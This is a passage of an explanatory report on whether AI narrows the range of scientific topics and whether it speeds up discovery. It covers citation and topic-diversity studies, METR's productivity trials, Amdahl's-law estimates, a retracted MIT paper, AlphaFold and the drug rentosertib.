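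Hao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many scientists cite the same popular paper but don't build on each other's work. But the formula also gives popular papers lower scores. Suppose each follow-on paper cites the three before it. With ten such papers, engagement is 24 ÷ 45, or 53%. With twenty, it is 54 ÷ 190, or 28%, although scientists are still citing each other's work at the same rate. AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, and the formula does not adjust for this, so popularity may account for some of the 22%.

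Another finding from the same study suggests a further explanation. Hao and colleagues measured the distance between each paper and the papers that cite it, and found that papers citing AI work covered a range 3.46% broader than papers citing other work. A new way to classify images, for example, may be useful to cardiologists, geologists and botanists, who have little reason to cite one another. Lower engagement would then result from the paper's wide use.

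Hao and colleagues also looked for signs that scientists were duplicating each other's work. They compared 590 million pairs of papers that cited the same original paper. Papers that did not cite each other were usually further apart than papers that did. But the closest pairs with no citation between them were 76.5% closer together than the closest pairs with one, which may mean that some scientists did nearly the same study without knowing it. However, there were more than ten times as many pairs with no citation between them, which weakens the comparison because a larger group is more likely to contain an extreme case.

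Citations were also more unequal in AI research. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper has them all, was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for other papers. The top 22% of AI papers received 80% of the citations. Many AI papers are recent and have had little time to be cited, which could explain part of the difference.

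### Where the data are

To find out why AI-augmented papers cluster, Hao and colleagues compared topics with a lot of AI research to topics with little. AI use was related to how much data was available, but had almost no relation to how popular a topic was, how highly cited it already was or how much priority funders gave it. This supports Evans's explanation, though a topic may also have a lot of data because scientists have long considered it important and paid to collect the data.

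Some questions will probably never have much data. Hao and colleagues give the example of how natural phenomena began. They worry that AI moves scientists away from such foundational questions and towards operational ones, such as how to predict an outcome more accurately.

### A narrow set of papers need not narrow science

According to Hao and colleagues' abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". The 4.63% compares two groups of papers, so it does not measure the collective volume. A narrow group can grow without making the whole narrower. In the two-dimensional example, adding a hundred papers at (0, 0) to the original four leaves KE at 1. Science would have many more papers on one subject and just as many on the others.

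AI narrows science only if it displaces other work. If the scientist who wrote the paper at (5, 0) had instead trained a neural network on a popular dataset, that unusual paper would not exist, and KE would have stayed at 1 instead of rising to 4. To detect this, researchers would have to know what scientists would have studied without AI, or at least whether they dropped questions with little data when they started using AI. Hao and colleagues' comparison of samples cannot show either.

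AI-augmented papers were also only 0.75% of the papers in the study, too few to have displaced much other research. But that is an average since 1980, and the share has grown quickly. Among 2024 papers that reported a method, Castro-Torres and colleagues estimate that 10.7% of those in the physical sciences and engineering used AI in the research, compared with 4.4% in the life sciences and 3.8% in the health sciences. These figures are probably too low, because they come from abstracts, which leave out many methods. In the journal *PLOS ONE*, the researchers found AI methods in 2.1% of abstracts but 7.6% of full texts. If a tenth of a field's papers use AI, and their authors would otherwise have studied a wider range of questions, the loss could be noticeable.

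### More scientists are entering new fields

Zheng and colleagues come closer to testing for displacement, because they followed individual scientists. They sorted the papers that 775,323 people, mostly in biomedicine, published from 2011 to 2025 into 26 broad fields. The share of scientists who published in at least one field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, which was 23% higher than the pre-2023 trend predicted. The average number of fields a scientist published in each year rose from 2.3 to 2.8.

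The selection of scientists could have exaggerated the increase. The study included only scientists with at least three papers from 2023 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. This favours people who were productive in those years, and people who publish more have more chances to enter a new field. However, the increase remained after Zheng and colleagues compared each scientist with herself and adjusted for how many papers she published each year.

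They also measured how far each paper moved from its author's recent work, by comparing the fields it cited with those the author had cited in the previous three years. This "pivot size" is 0 if the mix of fields is the same and 1 if it is completely different. It fell gradually from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then rose to 0.242 in 2025. Among the most experienced scientists it rose from 0.223 to 0.256, while among junior ones it hardly changed. The largest shifts were among scientists in poorer countries where English is not the main language, probably driven by those in China.

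Science can narrow even when individual scientists explore new fields, if many of them crowd into the same one. If 100 biologists from different specialities all moved into machine learning, each would be exploring, but biology as a whole would become narrower. More biomedical scientists did also publish in engineering and AI, but two further results suggest that scientists did not all move to the same place. Those who left their main field spread out more evenly across other fields than before, and in the major fields, papers became more evenly distributed over more than 3,000 topics.

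LLMs may have made such moves easier. Zheng and colleagues compared 244,062 scientists whose recent papers had a high LLM share with 211,911 whose papers had almost none, matching them by career stage, field, type of country and output. The scientists with a high share explored more, but they had also done so before ChatGPT, so much of the gap is a selection effect. The gap widened after 2022, which could mean that LLMs helped already adventurous scientists explore even more, or that the gap would have widened anyway.

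### Has the whole literature become narrower?

Large-scale displacement should make the papers in a field more alike. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each field and year, they measured how much the scientific terms differed between the papers in 100,000 random pairs.

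They measure topic diversity as the average Jensen–Shannon distance over all pairs of papers. The distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. If half the terms in one paper are "liver" and half are "fibrosis", while another paper is half "liver" and half "asthma", their distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. Two real papers chosen at random share so few terms that their distance is usually around 0.98. One unusual paper has almost no effect on the average, but it can have a larger effect on the measure of knowledge extent.

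Diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell by 0.016 over the decade, but the decline was nearly steady from 2015 and slowed slightly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the field's growing focus on deep learning and generative AI. "Large language models" was not among the 1,000 most common terms in computer science in 2015, but ranked 21st in 2025. Here AI narrowed a field by becoming its main subject, and the narrowing began well before scientists could use ChatGPT in their work.

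In the health and life sciences, diversity fell faster after 2022, but much of the growing similarity came from standard passages that journals now require, such as statements about licences, conflicts of interest and who contributed what. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the decline disappeared.

They may have removed too many phrases. The list includes "datasets", "data processing" and "statistical analysis", which appear in standard statements but also in descriptions of research. If biomedical scientists were moving towards questions with plenty of data, as Hao and colleagues suggest, they would use these phrases more often, and deleting them would hide part of the change.

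Some decline also remained in the health sciences after the phrases were gone. Bekkerman and colleagues calculated that the data favoured a faster decline after 2022 over no change by about seven to one. Without 2025, though, the evidence slightly favoured no change. For the life sciences, they could not rule out an extra fall of up to 0.0044, more than a quarter of the fall in computer science over the decade. They had only three years of data after 2022, and many biomedical projects take longer than that to reach a journal.

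### Why the results differ

| Study | Kind of AI | What it compares | How it measures breadth | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Mostly machine learning used as a research method | AI-augmented papers and other papers | Most unusual paper in a sample of 1,000 | 1980–2025 |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | AI used as a research method | Papers that use AI and other papers | Share of papers in the top five topics | Since the early 2000s |
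| Zheng and colleagues | LLMs, which anyone could use from late 2022 | Scientists before and after 2022 | Fields in which each scientist publishes | 2011–2025 |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | LLMs, which anyone could use from late 2022 | Each year's papers before and after 2022 | Average difference between two random papers | 2015–2025 |

The kind of AI probably matters most. A neural network that recognises scarring needs thousands of images, so it draws scientists to topics for which those images exist. A scientist can use an LLM to read about a rare disease, write the code for a small study or draft the paper, and none of this requires a large dataset. Specialised models could therefore concentrate research on fewer topics, while LLMs help scientists study a wider range. Hao and colleagues found the same narrowing in papers published since 2023, but they call that analysis preliminary, and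 they do not count papers written with an LLM's help as AI-augmented.

The unit of analysis also matters, because clustering among a small minority of papers barely affects the average for a whole field. If 4% of papers use AI, only 0.16% of random pairs consist of two AI papers. If those pairs had an average distance of 0.90 instead of 0.98, the average for the whole field would fall by about 0.0001, less than a tenth of the unexplained decline in the health sciences. Bekkerman and colleagues could not have detected such clustering, and it would have made little difference to the range of subjects the field covers.

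Two teams, using different classifiers and different measures, found that AI-augmented papers cover fewer topics than other papers. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Bekkerman and colleagues compared these two groups, so their results don't overturn that finding. It is still uncertain how much of the gap comes from AI itself and how much comes from comparing papers that share a method with papers that don't.

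There is little evidence so far that AI has narrowed science as a whole. Outside computer science, the literature was about as varied in 2025 as before ChatGPT, though this is less certain for biomedicine, and more scientists were working in fields new to them. Messeri and Crockett could still be right, because all four studies counted published papers and so would miss questions that nobody pursued. A monoculture of methods could also develop without any change in topics, for example if scientists studied as many diseases as before but used the same model for all of them.

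### Making neglected questions easier to study

If scientists choose topics because data are available, funders can change what they study by paying for new data. The University of Chicago's summary of Hao and colleagues' work recommends incentives for research in areas where data are scarce. Hao and colleagues themselves want AI systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data through observation and experiment, because they think major discoveries have most often come from new ways of seeing nature.

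Evans's group also suggests using predictive models to flag results they failed to predict, so that scientists can look for the reason. In the liver laboratory, one such result might be a patient whose scarring healed when the model had predicted it would get worse. Many of these surprises will be measurement errors, so someone needs time to check them.

Established scientists are in the best position to study neglected questions. A postdoc who spends two years collecting tissue from 40 patients with a rare disease may have one paper when she applies for a job, while a competitor who used an existing dataset has four. Funding the collection would not solve her problem unless hiring committees also credited her for creating a dataset others can use.

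## Does AI speed up discovery?

AI could concentrate research on fewer subjects and still be worthwhile if discoveries came sooner. But saving time on a task does not necessarily speed up discovery. Suppose an LLM lets the student in the liver laboratory analyse her data in one day instead of three. If she spends the two days she saves on another paper, she publishes more. The laboratory makes more discoveries a year only if her extra work shows something new and true, and patients benefit only if a discovery leads to a treatment that works. Most published figures measure time per task or papers per scientist. There is much less evidence on discoveries, and almost none on approved drugs.

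### What scientists say they save

Scientists in Google's survey reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, and Codreanu and colleagues found that the scientists put most of that time back into research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, the same work would take nearly 47 hours without AI, or about 1.2 times as long. Scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that their work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). They estimated that coding alone would take nearly three times as long, 许悦 reports.

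The estimates differ partly because the scientists were estimating different things. A working week includes teaching and meetings, whereas OpenAI's figure is an average over eight kinds of research work. OpenAI's respondents were also probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists.

In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Codreanu says that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If the seven hours saved do not already account for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking has just over five left.

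Scientists working on the same task can disagree widely about how much time AI saved them. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a group of climate scientists wrote a report with an AI assistant and then estimated how much it had sped them up. All of them estimated at least a twofold speedup, but 54% chose two to three times and 31% chose more than ten times.

People may also save time on work that matters little. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, more than a third of them academics or PhD students. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times faster. The median estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of her data. Building it by hand would have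 taken her far longer, but without AI she might not have built it at all. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so even the lower figures may come from unusually keen users.

### Timing people at work

METR had reason to distrust such estimates. In early 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them time and afterwards believed it had, but tasks with AI took 19% longer, so their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

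In OpenAI's survey, the estimate that work would take 1.9 times as long without AI is equivalent to a 47% time saving. If the scientists overestimated the saving by 40 percentage points, as those developers did, the actual saving would be 7%. Today's scientists may not be as wrong as the developers, who were using models that are now long out of date, but no one has timed the scientists' work.

METR has since run two more experiments. Ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

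| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | AI allowed or not | 19% more time with AI (2% to 39% more) |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | AI allowed or not | 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | AI allowed or not | 4% less time with AI (15% less to 9% more) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 | Fable 5 users needed 4.4 hours to match eight hours' work with Opus 4.6 |

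The late-2025 results probably understate the benefit. METR (2026) reports that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and that 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a hint of this. AI cut task time by about 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

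In the newest experiment, METR avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) puts the newer model's advantage at 1.8 times. The benefit over working without AI could be larger, but the pilot could not measure it. The pilot also covered only one task, whose result a computer can score immediately, and agents do best on that kind of work.

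### Faster coding without more finished software

A programmer who writes code faster does not necessarily finish more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies as they adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing changes at companies that had adopted the tools with changes at those that had not yet. Coding agents increased lines written by 30% and code changes submitted for review by 23%. The number of tasks that reached customers as working software did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

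The delay was in code review, where colleagues took longer over each change, wrote more comments and sent more changes back. Journals and preprint servers have had a very similar problem, although a company can order its staff to review more.

A better model may not help much either. In June 2026, an American export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of its users went back to an older Claude model. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary of a study by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that the amount of code developers completed and merged into their projects barely changed. The period was short, and developers may have saved their hardest tasks for Fable's return. But the result suggests that the 1.8-fold gain in METR's pilot may not carry over to ordinary work.

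### How one slow step limits a whole project

Computer scientists have long used a simple formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a partial improvement speeds up a whole process. Let p be the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster it makes that share. The rest of the project, 1 − p, takes as long as before, while the faster share takes p ÷ s. So:

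total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose the liver project takes 30 months. Reading, analysis and writing take 12 of them (40%), and growing cells and running experiments take the other 18. If AI makes the first group of tasks three times faster, they take four months and the project takes 22:

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.36

If AI did those tasks instantly, the 30-month project would still take 18 months, so it would be at most 1.67 times as fast. To go faster, the laboratory would have to speed up the experiments.

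The 40% is close to one estimate for science in general. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's study of how scientists use Claude, puts data analysis at 27.6% of research time and writing at 16.0%. Making both three times faster would make research about 1.4 times as fast. Gathering data takes another 28.6%, and scientists use Claude for it much less, especially when it involves handling patients or chemicals. These shares are rough because they come from a dataset that researchers built largely with an LLM. They also leave out teaching, peer review and other duties, which take up 63.4% of researchers' working time.

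Anthropic used such figures in an economic model of research output. In statistics and computer science, current AI could roughly double output, and fully automating every non-physical step could raise it 15 to 16 times. The company presents these as scenarios, not forecasts. By the simple formula, a limit of 16 means physical steps take about 6% of the time, which is believable for statistics but not for the liver laboratory.

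### A growing backlog of untested ideas

When AI speeds up only the early steps of research, work piles up before the slower ones. About 44% of the scientists in Google's survey said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall notes that Google recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The survey also has no comparison group. Funding for experiments became scarcer in the United States over the same two years, which could lengthen a backlog even without AI.

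Automated laboratories could shorten the slow steps. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that so far they can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Experiments with animals are much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

A longer list of hypotheses is still useful if it contains better ones. Suppose the liver laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and one in ten is right. If an LLM triples the number of hypotheses, the laboratory still tests ten and makes one discovery. But if AI helps it choose, so that two in ten are right, it makes twice as many discoveries without doing any experiment faster. The formula leaves out this gain because it holds the laboratory's work constant. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that even where experiments limit the speed of research, AI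 can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses and improve the design of the next experiment.

There is little evidence yet on how large this gain is. Co-Scientist's success with drugs for liver fibrosis is encouraging, but LLMs have generally been poor judges of research ideas. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) quotes Codreanu's view that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not yet do well.

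### The materials study that MIT disowned

For about six months, economists thought *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* was strong evidence that AI speeds up discovery. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted the paper in November 2024. It reported that a large American company had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to its 1,018 scientists in random order. The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes.

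The paper seemed to answer the question that surveys and timed tasks leave open, because it tracked ideas from the laboratory to patents and products. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, apparently because the best could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing. It reported that 82% of the scientists enjoyed their work less. Two prominent MIT economists praised the paper, and newspapers and policy reports cited it.

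In early 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research questioned whether the laboratory and the tool existed as described. MIT investigated, and in May 2025 it announced it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to remove the paper and said the author was no longer at the university. MIT did not publish its findings, citing student privacy.

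The paper can no longer be used as evidence for any of its results. These include the gains in materials, patents and prototypes, and also the claims about unequal benefits and lower job satisfaction, which many people cited separately. Those claims may still be true. Experts do seem better at spotting an AI's mistakes, for example, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere. Reviews of AI and science from 2024 or 2025 may rely on the paper, so this is worth checking. No comparable experiment in a working laboratory seems to have replaced it.

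### Measuring progress at an AI company

AI companies are an unusual place to measure the speed of research, because they test each new model on the same tasks. A team from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, examining test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

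This estimate is closer to a measure of progress than hours saved, but it is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so a laboratory that waits for cells to grow should expect a smaller gain.

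### What AlphaFold did for later research

AlphaFold is the best-known case of AI removing a bottleneck in laboratory science. Kohli, in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, calls protein folding a "root node" problem, because many other lines of research depend on solving it. Finding one protein's structure by experiment can take months or years. By 2022, Google DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times the number of structures in the main public archive of experimental results.

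AlphaFold's sudden arrival also makes its effects easier to study, and Codreanu and colleagues cite 2026 work on them by Hill and Stein, Gans and Mohnen, Qian, and Cavalli. Such studies have to estimate what would have happened without AlphaFold. One natural comparison is between proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021, for which a prediction added little, and proteins that had none. If research on the second group then grew faster, AlphaFold would be a likely cause, provided the two groups had shown similar trends before 2021. The earlier trends matter because scientists had usually worked out the structures of important proteins first, so research on the rest might have followed a different path anyway.

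Comparing laboratories is easier but less convincing. Google DeepMind has publicised an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation, in which scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Laboratories that were already growing may have been quicker to adopt it, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, an increase is plausible because a predicted structure helps scientists interpret blurred or incomplete images of a real protein, so it can speed up the experiment instead of replacing it. This fits the University of Virginia finding that scientists kept using imaging after AlphaFold 2 appeared.

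Having more protein structures does not automatically lead to more medicines. The head of the liver laboratory could look up her protein's predicted shape in seconds, but she still would not know whether blocking the protein helps patients.

### Rentosertib, from target to trial

The drug rentosertib shows where AI can save time in medicine. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to develop drugs, designed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. AI analysis of biological data pointed to a protein called TNIK as a possible cause of the scarring. Generative models then proposed molecules that might block it, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones. Insilico says it took about 18 months from choosing the protein to having a drug candidate ready for safety studies.

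*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimated how long each stage of drug development usually takes. Getting from a chosen protein to a candidate drug takes about 4.5 years, safety studies before human trials take one year, and the trials and approval take eight, for a total of 13.5 years. If AI cut the first stage to 1.5 years and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 10.5 years, making the whole process about 1.3 times faster.

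Rentosertib's history so far fits that pattern. Insilico had its candidate in early 2021 but did not publish results from the drug's first trial in patients with the disease until June 2025. In the trial, 71 patients in China took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. Groups that small can differ by chance, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The drug has not yet been approved.

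AI cannot easily shorten the remaining stages. The disease usually worsens over months or years, so doctors have to follow patients for about that long to see whether a drug slows it. AI might help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. One drug is too little evidence to tell whether AI does this, and Insilico's example may not be typical because the company had an incentive to publicise its fastest success.

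### Could more papers slow science down?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI could slow discovery, which would be worse than speeding up some tasks and leaving discovery as slow as before. *Could AI slow science?* (2025) starts from what they call the production–progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by most attempts to measure it, scientific progress has stayed level or slowed. If producing papers were the bottleneck, progress should have risen sharply. Requarth borrows their comparison with a motorway where a tollbooth causes the delay, so adding lanes does not help.

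AI-written papers would add to the number published, and more papers can also slow discovery. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers and found that in fields that publish very many papers a year, citations concentrate on work that is already famous. Readers cannot keep up, so they rely on well-known work, and a new idea is less likely to become established.

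Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about errors. In an earlier review, they found that a mistake called leakage had affected at least 294 papers in 17 fields that used machine learning. Leakage means information from the test data gets into the training data, and software that simplifies machine learning makes this mistake easy to make. If the liver laboratory trained a model on some scans of a patient and tested it on other scans of the same patient, the model might recognise the patient instead of the scarring, and its accuracy would look far too high.

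Their third concern is that accurate predictions can delay understanding. Astronomers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth kept improving their predictions by adding more circles to their model. With AI, they could have added circles much faster and had less reason to look for a better theory.

The most serious objection is that the paradox may instead arise because discoveries get harder as scientists use up the easy ones, so progress can stay level only if scientists do ever more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that doubling the number of components on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. On this view, the growth in research has kept progress from slowing, and science needs a large supply of cheap AI labour. The recent proofs in mathematics support this explanation, because AI settled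 famous questions that decades of human work had not.

The objection is convincing for research whose results a computer can check, but weaker where other scientists have to read, repeat and accept a finding before anyone can build on it. Bloom and colleagues counted the researchers behind measurable advances such as faster chips, and a researcher who can test an idea contributes more to such advances than an extra manuscript does. Narayanan and Kapoor have not shown that the growing number of papers caused the slowdown, since both could result from science becoming larger and more difficult.

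Both arguments depend on whether AI relieves the step that causes the delay. Requarth cites an estimate that American scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration. If AI halved that and scientists spent the saved time on research, their research time would rise by about 40%. However, easier grant writing has so far brought more applications, which create more administration. According to EconoTimes, 52% of the scientists in OpenAI's survey named a shortage of time or staff among the main limits on their research, and 44% named a shortage of money. An agent can do some of the work that a laboratory lacks staff for, but the laboratory still has to pay for cells, chemicals and microscope time.
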